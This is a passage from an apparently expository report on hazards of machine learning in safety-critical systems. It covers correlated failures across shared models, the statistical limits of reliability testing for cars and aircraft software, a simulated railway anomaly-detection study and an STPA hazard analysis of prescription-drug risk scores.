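Even without a reviewer, some errors may still be caught. If a driverless car misjudges a gap, the other driver may brake. Designers can also add safeguards, such as a second sensor that stops the car. But removing the reviewer removes the chance that a person in the car will notice that something is wrong.

### When many sites share one fault

Expected harm is an average, so it doesn't show how harms cluster. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different tool, and each tool independently has a 1 percent chance of a hidden defect. On average, 10 hospitals will have a defective tool. If all 1,000 use the same model, with the same 1 percent chance of a hidden defect, the average is still 10, but either every hospital has the defect or none does.

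| | 1,000 independent tools | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals affected | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no hospital is affected | 0.004 percent | 99 percent |
| Chance that more than 20 are affected | Under 0.2 percent | 1 percent |
| Chance that all 1,000 are affected | Practically zero | 1 percent |

When hospitals share one model, most of the possible outcomes are better than with separate models, because usually no hospital has a defect. The worst case is a common-cause failure, in which the same defect affects every hospital at once.

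Whether this clustering adds to the expected harm depends on how well the rest of the health service can cope. If neighbouring hospitals can take in the patients of up to 50 affected hospitals, that is practically always enough when the tools are independent. With the shared model, there is a 1 percent chance that 950 hospitals have nowhere to send their patients, which adds an average of 9.5 hospitals without cover. The average harm therefore rises even though the average number of defects stays the same.

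Real systems usually fall somewhere between full independence and complete sharing. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when they always coincide. For n systems with the same correlation between each pair, the number of independent systems that would give an equally steady average is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 hospitals and a correlation of only 0.1, n_eff is about 10.

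*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) applies this idea to language models that forecast answers to yes-or-no questions. The errors of ten copies of one model had an average correlation of 0.68, which made the copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. For models from different families, the correlation was 0.40, and ten were worth about 2.2. Ten copies trading in a simulated market were right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for one model alone, but the difference was within the margin of error. The study did not involve safety-critical systems, but correlated errors also reduce the benefit of using several models to check one another in those systems.

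### How alike different models' errors are

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Much of their work is about hiring, where they worry that if one employer's software wrongly rejects an applicant, every other employer's software will too.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring how much systems' failures overlap by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two systems each fail 10 percent of people, the expected share is 1 percent, so if 5 percent of people are failed by both, the ratio is 5. In the paper's experiments, training systems on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Building systems on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects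 that depended on the adaptation method. Developers who share a foundation model may therefore still have some control over how similar their systems' errors are.

Commercial systems also tend to fail on the same inputs. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied products from companies such as Google, Microsoft and IBM on eleven datasets. On one set of spoken commands, three speech recognition products failed on 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 percent of the recordings. If their failures were independent, all three would have failed together on about 2.7 percent, but they did so on 12.9 percent, nearly five times as many.

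Some recordings may be harder than others, and the comparison does not correct for that. Toups and colleagues deliberately left difficulty out because what is hard for a model may be easy for a person, and they had no trouble labelling the examples they inspected in another of the datasets. For a hospital choosing a backup, the size of the overlap matters more than the reason for it, because a second product that fails on the same patients is a poor safeguard for them.

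People can also make errors on the same cases. On one set of skin images, board-certified dermatologists were more alike than the models in which images they got right or wrong, so replacing doctors with models need not increase shared failure. However, the models' results were more alike for darker skin than for lighter skin, which an average over all patients would have hidden. The doctors' results were about as alike for both.

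Buying models from different suppliers may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when those came from different companies and had different designs.

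*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found something similar in simulated financial markets, where two strong models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting suppliers may overstate how diverse a group of models is, and recommends studying how the models behave and checking the result against actual failures.

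This evidence comes from language models and may not hold for mammogram readers or vehicle sensors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier findings that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. A buyer who tests for such disagreement may find a second model that reduces the risk of shared failure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists shared failure among the risks to look for at the outset when language models work in teams, because it arises from the choice of models in the specification.

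### Whether sharing does harm without a defect

Sharing a model can make decisions worse even when the model works as intended. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its ranked list. If they use the same list, the second firm gets the runner-up. A second firm that makes its own list judges the candidates independently, which can improve its choice more than the shared list's extra accuracy would. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that each firm does best to adopt, even though the two firms together would hire better people if neither used it.

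The result depends on competition for the same candidates, and hospitals screening for tumours do not compete in that way. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that the loss does not seem grave in one type of hiring market. The part that applies to safety is the value of an independent second assessment, which a screening programme does not get by running the same model twice on the same image.

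Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the usual objections to monoculture are weaker than they appear. Raghavan also co-wrote the hiring proof. Their main reply to the worry that monoculture shuts people out of work is that the number of jobs is fixed. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, 10 people will be without work whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Sharing one changes which people are left out, but it isn't clear that it makes any particular group more likely to be excluded.

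That reply doesn't transfer well to safety-critical systems. Hedden and Raghavan accept that it fails if firms hire everyone above a fixed score, because different algorithms would then give more people a job somewhere. Medical diagnosis is closer to this case. When a model misses one woman's tumour, no other woman gets a diagnosis in exchange, and a second hospital with a different model might have found the tumour.

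When all outcomes depend on one algorithm, investigators may find it easier to detect and remove a fault.

### How much use there is

The most complete public count is for medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, which it notes is not exhaustive. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, including 335 in 2025. Three-quarters were in radiology. New versions of a product can appear as separate entries, and merging them left 1,195 devices.

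The calculation needs the number of decisions, which none of these figures gives directly. An authorised device may be in thousands of hospitals or in none, and a single product can produce many outputs. The Epic Deterioration Index scores each patient 96 times a day, so the eleven RWJBarnabas Health hospitals that use it would generate about 317,000 scores a day if each had 300 patients. But most scores lead to no action, and successive scores for one patient are closely related, so the number of patients is probably the better multiplier.

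The scale of a driverless car service is naturally measured by distance. Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in five areas of the United States. In an earlier update, it reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. If a software fault caused one extra injury crash per million miles, a fleet driving that much would have at least four extra crashes a week, while a trial fleet driving 40,000 miles a week would have one about every six months.

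Estimating the total harm from learned models requires knowing how many are in use, and counts are much harder to find for aviation, rail, power grids and public benefits. The National Academies describe how models can predict congestion, forecast electricity demand and warn of equipment failures, but they give no count of installations and present many of these uses as potential. The literature covers rail and public benefits through individual cases, such as ProRail's wagon cameras and the risk classification system in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

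### How fast the technology is changing

Alshahrani estimates that annual FDA authorisations grew by about 35 percent a year from 2016 to 2025, doubling roughly every 2.3 years. Growth may have slowed since. The FDA granted 181 authorisations in the first half of 2026 and 176 in the same months of 2025, although late entries could raise the 2026 figure.

General measures of AI progress are less useful for safety-critical work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a "time horizon" for each model, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks are software work that a computer can score. METR also has few tasks long enough to challenge the strongest models, so its estimates for those models are imprecise.

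A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds on about half of ten-hour tasks, which is far less reliable than a safety engineer wants. If it were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, it would succeed 99.9 percent of the time only on tasks shorter than about 52 seconds. The assumption of a constant failure rate is crude, but the example shows roughly how far apart the two standards are.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores on many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. A higher score means that a model does better on test problems overall, but the index does not measure how often the model fails in any operational domain. The National Academies conclude that general performance measures are usually not enough to evaluate safety, and call for measures tied to particular scenarios. They describe a racing drone whose learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second.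 After the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions easily outperformed it.

The US Census Bureau measures adoption by asking firms whether they use AI. A firm that drafts letters with a chatbot and one that lets a model control a furnace can both answer yes. The share of firms using AI can therefore rise a great deal with little change in safety-critical use.

General progress still matters to a hazard analyst, because when a model can suddenly do a new task tolerably well, people have a reason to try using it for that task. This is especially true of foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks without building a new model for each. The National Academies consider that the performance of foundation models currently falls short of safety standards.

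### What a new version leaves behind

Frequent updates leave less time to gather experience with each version. At a million decisions a day, a version that lasts a year makes 365 million decisions, while one that lasts 30 days makes 30 million. Suppose a fault occurs on average once in 100 million decisions. It would occur three or four times during the first version's life, but there is about a 74 percent chance that the second version would be replaced before the fault occurred. The next version may still contain it. A cumulative record such as Waymo's 271.3 million miles combines miles driven by different versions, and how much of an old record applies to a new version is a question for testing.

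Updates can also introduce faults. If each new version has a 10 percent chance of containing the fault from the first example, which causes 10 harms a day and takes 30 days to find, each release adds 30 expected harms. Four releases a year then add 120 expected harms, compared with 30 for a single release. If the four updates are smaller and each has only a 2.5 percent chance of containing the fault, the yearly total is 30 again. More frequent releases therefore raise the expected harm unless the risk per release falls as quickly as the number of releases rises. With learned models, the risk may not fall that quickly, because retraining on a few new examples can change the model's answers to inputs that the developer never meant to affect.

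Fast change also puts models to uses that nobody analysed when the equipment was designed. In neurology, Alshahrani found 6 authorisations from 2020 to 2022 and 53 from 2023 to June 2026, including 21 for surgical navigation and robotic guidance. The FDA reviewed all of these, but 96 percent of all entries on its list went through a procedure in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Earlier research that he cites traced many AI devices cleared this way back to devices with no AI functions. A hazard analysis of the original device could hardly have covered the errors of a learned model.

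About a quarter of the entries are for imaging systems, such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, that contain AI functions. Alshahrani notes that users may be less aware of these functions than of separate software. A radiology department could start using a model by replacing an old scanner, without anyone deciding to adopt machine learning.

### When scale reduces harm

A shared model lets people find and correct a fault sooner. In the earlier example of 1,000 hospitals, suppose a defect causes one harm a month at each affected hospital, investigators recognise it after 20 harms, and the repair takes another month.

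With independent tools, each of the 10 or so affected hospitals must find its own defect, which takes 20 months and results in 21 harms per hospital, or about 210 in all. With one shared model and one shared reporting system, if the model is defective, 20 harms occur within a day and another 1,000 during the month of repair. The chance of a defect is only 1 percent, so the expected harm is about 10, roughly a twentieth of the figure for independent tools.

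This seems to me the best argument against treating scale as a danger in itself, but nearly all of the advantage comes from sharing reports. If the hospitals use one model but each investigates alone, each again needs 20 months. The shared model would then cause 21,000 harms if it had the defect, and the expected harm would go back to 210. Before the model is in use, a buyer can settle in the contract whether hospitals pool their reports.

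Better models may also err less. The National Academies report that the best error rate on the ImageNet photographs fell from 26 percent to under 3 percent with deep learning, the type of machine learning that uses large neural networks. If error rates in a safety-critical task fell as much, total errors would rise only if use grew more than about ninefold. But an improvement may do little for the people who most need it. Toups and colleagues studied what happened when one of three commercial systems improved from one year to the next. Cases that both other systems also got wrong made up 27 percent of the errors it could have corrected, but only 10 percent of those it did correct. In one instance, an Amazon product that judges whether a text is positive or negative corrected 303 errors, and in each case at least one competitor had already been right.

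The people a model replaces also make mistakes, so a fair comparison subtracts the harm they would have caused. Waymo reports from its own analysis that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If that is right, crashes involving its cars will increase as the fleet grows, but total crashes on the roads will fall.

Delaying a model can also cause harm. Suppose that a sound model would prevent 5 harms a day compared with current practice, and that there is a 10 percent chance of a fault that would cause 300. Holding the model back for 30 days of analysis would allow 150 harms that a sound model would have prevented. Even if the analysis were certain to find the fault, it would prevent only 30 harms on average. On these figures, a team should look for hazards while designing the model, when the work need not delay anyone's treatment,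 rather than hold back a finished model for a month.

New models also tend to enter regulated functions slowly. According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA had not authorised any device based on generative AI or a large language model by September 2026. The FDA was inviting comments until 19 October 2026 on how it should assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. This delay gives analysts some time, but only for software that counts as a medical device. A doctor can still ask a general chatbot about a dose, which is a safety-critical use that no regulator has authorised.

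## Statistical and simulation studies of what testing can establish

Testing before deployment can show whether a model is safe enough when the failures of concern are fairly common. For the rarest and most serious failures, the tests would usually take too long to be practical. If testing could show the same for those failures, developers would have much less reason to analyse hazards early, because they could build the model, test it and release it only if it passed.

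### The rule of three

Suppose that a system has the same probability p of failing in every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After such a run, testers want to know how large p could still be. By convention, they reject any value of p that would have given a clean run less than a 5 percent chance. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

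(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n when n independent tests produce no errors. A model that makes no errors on 3,000 test images may still err on one image in 1,000. One error during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

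The rule also applies to operating time. If a system fails at a constant rate, t hours without a failure give an upper bound of 3/t failures per hour. A common requirement for critical aircraft equipment is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing that a system meets this requirement would take three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one unit or 340 years for a thousand units running side by side.

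The requirement is less extreme than it looks. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that a system that barely met it would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft carries many such systems, which raises the overall risk.

These calculations also rest on favourable assumptions. Ten thousand video frames from one sunny drive are nowhere near 10,000 independent trials, and under distribution shift the bound applies to conditions in which the model no longer operates.

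### Attempts to shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center examined several ways around the problem. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter per hour than the requirement above. A single unit that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure.

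Testing faster than real time helps with some systems. A flight controller handles about ten inputs a second, so it has 360,000 chances to fail in ten hours. For a system that receives one input a day but can be tested on ten a second, Butler and Finelli's expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. Many learned models are more like this second system. For example, a developer can run a mammogram reader on archived images much faster than a clinic could supply new ones. But someone also has to determine whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli point out, and with mammograms it can take years to learn which women had cancer.

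Cheaper computing has since made very long simulated tests feasible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and accepted this, but argued that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is faulty or the program that judges the answers is wrong.

Another idea was to repair each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the target would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

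Repairs improve reliability less and less as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system under test, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A tester is very unlikely to encounter any particular fault of this kind, though an analyst reading the design might notice it.

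Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean test should lead someone to believe if they began with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run without failure for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours and about a 0.1 percent chance of running for another million hours.

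### How many miles a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Human drivers had a record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites this figure from the study. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

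That distance is close to the minimum, and a single death during the test would raise it to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which roughly 96 people would die at the rate for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions. They concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

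Comparing rates of more frequent events takes much less driving. If a type of minor crash happened 100 times as often as a death, 2.75 million miles without such a crash would be enough for the same comparison. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles now almost equal RAND's 275 million, but the company drove them on public roads, where other people were already exposed to the risk.

### Starting from what engineers already know

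The RAND calculation ignores what engineers knew about a car before road testing. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) developed a way to include this knowledge, which they call conservative Bayesian inference. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. Few assessors could justify a complete set of starting probabilities, so the conservative version requires only part of the set and makes the assumptions least favourable to the car about the rest.

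An invented example shows how this works in a simple case. Let p be the human death rate and let ε be a tenth of it. Before any driving, the assessors have confidence θ that the car's death rate is no higher than ε. The least favourable possibility is that the rate is exactly ε with probability θ and otherwise just above p. After n miles without a death, their confidence that the car is no worse than a human driver is then

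θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

| Confidence before driving (θ) | Death-free miles needed to reach 95 percent |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 524 million |
| 50 percent | 300 million |
| 90 percent | 76 million |
| 95 percent | None |

Assessors who start at 90 percent need about 200 million fewer test miles than the RAND figure. Those who start at 50 percent get no reduction, and those who start at 95 percent need no test miles, so the result depends heavily on whether the starting figure is justified.

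Zhao and colleagues state the same condition explicitly. They expect substantial savings only where a car's design allows strong expectations of safety before road testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which extends the method, reaches the somewhat more hopeful conclusion that even limited prior knowledge can support useful conservative claims. Littlewood and Strigini were more sceptical. In their example, an engineer who will test a system for only 1,000 hours, but wants an even chance that it will run for a million hours without failure, essentially has to believe it has that chance before testing begins.

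Hazard analysis could help justify the starting confidence. If analysts show that a separate, simple device stops the car whenever its main computer freezes, assessors can reasonably be more confident. Whether to set that confidence at 70 or 90 percent is still a matter of judgement, and in this example the choice changes the test driving required by about 138 million miles.

### What an update does to the evidence

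All these calculations assume that the system stays the same throughout the test. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every 30 days covers about 17 million miles with each version. Even if nobody dies in those miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 17 deaths per 100 million miles for that version, roughly 16 times the human rate. After seventeen such versions, the fleet's total mileage would exceed the RAND distance, though no single version would have come close to passing the test.

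Discarding all the earlier miles is too strict because consecutive versions usually have much in common, but counting them in full assumes, too generously, that no update made the car more dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can increase the failure rate without limit, and that running the new version for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a repair. They report that in some large systems, repairs eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

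Confidence can fall quickly when engineers update a system without gathering new evidence. As a rough calculation, suppose they are 95 percent confident in the current version and 95 percent confident that the next update will do no harm. If the two doubts are independent, the engineers can be about 90 percent confident in the new version before testing it. After twelve such updates without further evidence, their confidence falls to 51 percent.

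To account for software updates, Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to data on how often human drivers took over from the software during 51 months of Waymo's public road tests. These models estimate how failure rates change as developers make repairs. Take-overs are common enough to show a trend, but the next update may not continue a falling trend, and fewer take-overs need not mean proportionally fewer deaths.

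Updates to learned models are unusually hard to test because retraining can change answers that nobody meant to change. Running the new version on stored test cases is quick and catches many regressions. But if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes those cases, they have in effect added them to its training data, and passing is then much weaker evidence of how the model will perform on new cases.

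### Ninety-seven percent and one in a billion

The National Academies contrast an image classifier's 97.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet with an error rate of one in a billion, which they describe as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. They give no unit for the error rate. George Pappas, the committee's chair, makes the same comparison in Frueh (2025), *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, which explains the target as a system free of errors 99.9999999 percent of the time.

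Accuracy is measured per image, while safety standards usually limit failures per hour. A limit of one failure per billion hours allows one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous operation, but a system that is wrong for a billionth of the time is wrong for about 0.03 seconds every year, which could be a single bad video frame.

To compare a rate per image with a rate per hour, an engineer needs to know how many images the system processes each hour. Butler and Finelli give the conversion. At ten images a second, a camera supplies 36,000 an hour, so a limit of one failure per billion hours allows about one dangerous error in 36 trillion images. A classifier with 97.0 percent accuracy would make 1,080 errors an hour. If all of them were dangerous, the gap would be much wider than the original comparison suggests.

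Most classification errors would not be dangerous. Confusing two breeds of dog counts as an error on ImageNet but rarely matters for driving, and a car that misses a pedestrian in one frame may detect them in the next, a tenth of a second later. But errors may be concentrated in the situations that matter most, and average accuracy would not show this.

Additional sensors can close part of the gap. Suppose that a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, each miss 3 percent of obstacles. If they fail independently, all three miss the same obstacle about 27 times in a million. With six such sensors, the rate would fall below one in a billion. But if heavy snow blinds every sensor in 0.1 percent of cases, the three together miss about 1,020 obstacles in a million, and adding more sensors of the same kind cannot bring that below 1,000.

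The same problem arises when separate teams write programs for the same task. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini nevertheless consider it clear that using several versions can be expected to be somewhat more reliable than using one.

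Testing the combined system doesn't solve the problem either. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. They might then assume that the versions fail independently and estimate a failure rate hundreds of times too low. Analysts can look for shared causes, such as a condition that would blind all the sensors at once, before a joint failure occurs.

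### Jacobs's freight trains

A single test score can also hide which errors a model makes. Jacobs showed this with a simulation of ProRail's smart cameras. The cameras record the wagons of passing freight trains and whether they carry hazardous goods, so that firefighters know what they are dealing with after a leak. Jacobs tested programs that look for mistakes in these records.

The real system was too early in development to provide data, so he generated records for 5,000 trains. Each train had between 1 and 20 wagons of three types, and only one type could carry hazardous goods. He then corrupted about 5 percent of the records, for example by changing a train's length or shuffling its wagon types. One learned classifier, a support vector machine, separated unusual records from normal ones with a boundary. Another, the local outlier factor, compared each record with its nearest neighbours.

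Jacobs scored the detectors by the area under the ROC curve. A detector usually gives each record a suspicion score, and an operator chooses the threshold for raising an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more faulty records but also flags more sound ones. The ROC curve plots the share of faulty records caught against the share of sound records flagged as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a random faulty record gets a higher suspicion score than a random sound one, so it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

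His classifiers gave only yes-or-no answers, so there was no threshold to adjust. The scores he reports match the average of the share of faulty records caught and the share of sound records passed.

| Method | Score | Faulty records caught | Faulty records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.84 | 175 | 70 | 165 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.84 | 170 | 75 | 95 |
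| Support vector machine with wagon lengths | 0.57 | 235 | 10 | 3,900 |
| The same, using 100,000 records | 0.87 | 190 | 55 | 195 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.91 | 200 | 40 | 0 |

The counts are per 5,000 records and come from rounded percentages. At first, the learned classifiers used only the length of the train and the number of wagons. Adding the length of each wagon introduced up to 20 new measurements per train, and the support vector machine then flagged most of the sound records. Jacobs suspected that it had too little data for so many measurements, and its recovery with 100,000 records supports this explanation. The result also favours testing, since a simple trial exposed a severe problem that a designer might not have expected useful information to cause.

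The hand-written rules did best. They flagged impossible wagon or train lengths and hazardous goods on the wrong type of wagon, and they had an advantage because Jacobs had built those regularities into the data himself. He expected the rules to do worse on real trains, which vary more.

Which of the two classifiers that scored 0.84 is more useful depends on how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm. Suppose a missed fault is 5 times as bad as having to check a false alarm. The support vector machine then has a weighted error total of 165 + 70 × 5 = 515, and the local outlier factor is better, with 95 + 75 × 5 = 470. If a missed fault could send firefighters unprepared to a chemical leak, it might be 100 times as bad. The totals become 7,165 and 7,595, and the support vector machine is better. The choice changes when a missed fault is about 14 times as bad as a false alarm, a figure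 that is approximate because of rounding.

The measure developers optimise also matters. When Jacobs tuned the support vector machine for accuracy (the share of all records classified correctly), the model raised almost no false alarms but missed three-quarters of the faulty records. Its accuracy was still about 96 percent because most records were sound.

When faults are rarer, a smaller share of alarms is genuine. In the simulation, about half of the support vector machine's alarms were genuine. If only 0.5 percent of records were faulty and the classifier behaved the same way, its score would still be 0.84, but fewer than one alarm in ten would be genuine, and staff might well stop checking them.

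Jacobs did not cross-validate his results (repeatedly test the classifiers on data held back from tuning) or calculate their statistical significance. He also tuned the classifiers with labels that a railway would not normally have. One result also looks odd. A version tuned for a different measure, the F1 score, was right about 97 percent of the time, so the search for the most accurate version should have found it. The simulation is good evidence that classifiers with equal scores can make different errors, but not that any of these methods would work best on a railway.

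### What tests leave to hazard analysis

Testing can show how many false alarms and misses a classifier produces, but people have to decide how much each kind of error matters. For ProRail, that depends on what firefighters would do with a wrong record and whether a false alarm would stop a train. Analysts can ask both questions before anyone builds a classifier, and the answers determine which classifier to choose. Analysts can also list conditions that the test should include, such as snow or an unreadable hazard label, so that a long run without errors doesn't come only from easy cases.

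Early analysis can also make the test feasible by lowering the reliability that the software must demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for the British nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure. Any further protection the plant needs has to come from separate safety equipment, which engineers can provide much more easily while they are still designing the plant.

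Hazard analysis can't provide a failure rate. Engineers use FMEA (Failure Mode and Effects Analysis), which lists how each part can fail and what follows, to find weak points in a design. The list doesn't show how often any of these failures will happen, or whether others are missing. Littlewood and Strigini recommend simple designs and a deliberate search for dangerous failures, but say that neither produces a probability of failure.

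A method's good record on earlier projects is only weak evidence that the next system will be safe enough. If the method has produced a sufficiently safe system in all of n projects, and we had no opinion about it beforehand, the expected chance of success in the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 92 percent, which is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, even if the new project closely resembles the old ones.

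According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for software but acknowledges that engineers can hardly use it to demonstrate extremely high reliability. Yet in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found that some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed at most one failure per billion demands, compared with one per 10 million for the Sizewell B reactor two decades earlier.

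They suggested setting a less demanding requirement for some systems, at least early in their operation, and openly treating the decision to use them as a political judgement about acceptable risk.

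## Trials of hazard analysis on machine learning systems

Hazard analysts record their work in diagrams and linked tables, which engineers turn into design requirements. Researchers have published several hazard analyses of machine learning systems. These analyses show fairly well how analysts do the work and what kinds of problems they find, but nobody in these trials measured whether fewer people came to harm.

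### A risk score for prescription drugs

All 50 US states have prescription drug monitoring programmes, which aim to reduce addiction, misuse and overdose deaths. Most require doctors and pharmacists to obtain a score for a patient's risk of misuse when they prescribe or dispense certain drugs. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023), in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, searched official websites and found that 27 of 51 programmes, including the District of Columbia's, relied on a learned model for the score. Many bought it from the same vendor, so one flaw could affect patients across much of the country.

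The team of five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert applied STPA to a typical programme. They had no access to a real scoring system or its data, so they worked from user manuals, pharmacy procedures, state laws and studies in which other researchers had rebuilt similar models. A state health department would have had much of the same information before it bought a score.

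STPA has four steps, and analysts often return to an earlier one as they learn more.

In the first step of STPA, analysts list the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Jatho and colleagues began with about 30 losses and merged them into five types: death, injury or disability; unequal treatment of different groups; social and economic damage, such as a lost job; worse health care; and pressure that drives patients to illegal or unsafe treatment. They then named 11 hazards, including too little prescribing, a wrongly high score and a doctor who abandons a patient, and recorded which losses each could cause. A leaked score could contribute to all five. The list of hazards also includes "problematic/biased data", which under STPA's definition is a cause of hazards rather than a hazard.

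In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The team drew seven main loops and studied two closely. In one, the score influences a patient's care. In the other, developers decide what problem the model should solve, what data to use and what the model should optimise. The diagram drew attention to the fact that the programme also adds up the scores of all of a doctor's patients, so a doctor may turn away a patient with a high score to protect the total. An examination of the model would miss this pressure on doctors.

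The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. For every instruction or decision in the diagram, the analysts ask whether it could lead to a hazard if it is missing, is given, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or stops too soon. Jatho and colleagues replaced the question about duration with one about size, which suits a score better. Their answers for the risk score were as follows.

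| Condition | Hazards that could follow |
|---|---|
| No score, so the system shows zero | Too much prescribing, if the patient is prone to addiction |
| A score appears | Abandonment, less effective treatment, a patient who gives up on medical care |
| Too early or too late | Not applicable |
| Too low | Too much prescribing, a wrong score, too many misses |
| Too high | Too little prescribing, a wrong score, abandonment, less effective treatment, a patient who gives up on medical care, too many false alarms |

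That makes four unsafe control actions, and the developers' decisions added nine more. The answer on timing is questionable, because if a pharmacy takes a week to report what it has dispensed, the score is a week out of date. Another team might well have listed that as a hazard.

In the fourth step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen or why a safe one might still lead to harm. One scenario concerned the score's purpose. States set up the programmes to reduce addiction and overdoses, but the team concluded that the score's actual target was drug diversion, meaning the illegal sale or misuse of prescription drugs. A score could reduce diversion and still push patients with untreated pain towards street drugs. Nationally, diversion and opioid prescribing fell as states adopted the programmes, while overdose deaths rose. This is consistent with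 the scenario but doesn't establish it, because deaths from illicit fentanyl were also rising in those years.

Jatho and colleagues report that they identified this mismatch almost at once using STPA, whereas earlier researchers had needed a substantial study to find it. The comparison is not quite fair, because the team drew on research about these scores and may have known what to look for.

### From a loss to a design requirement

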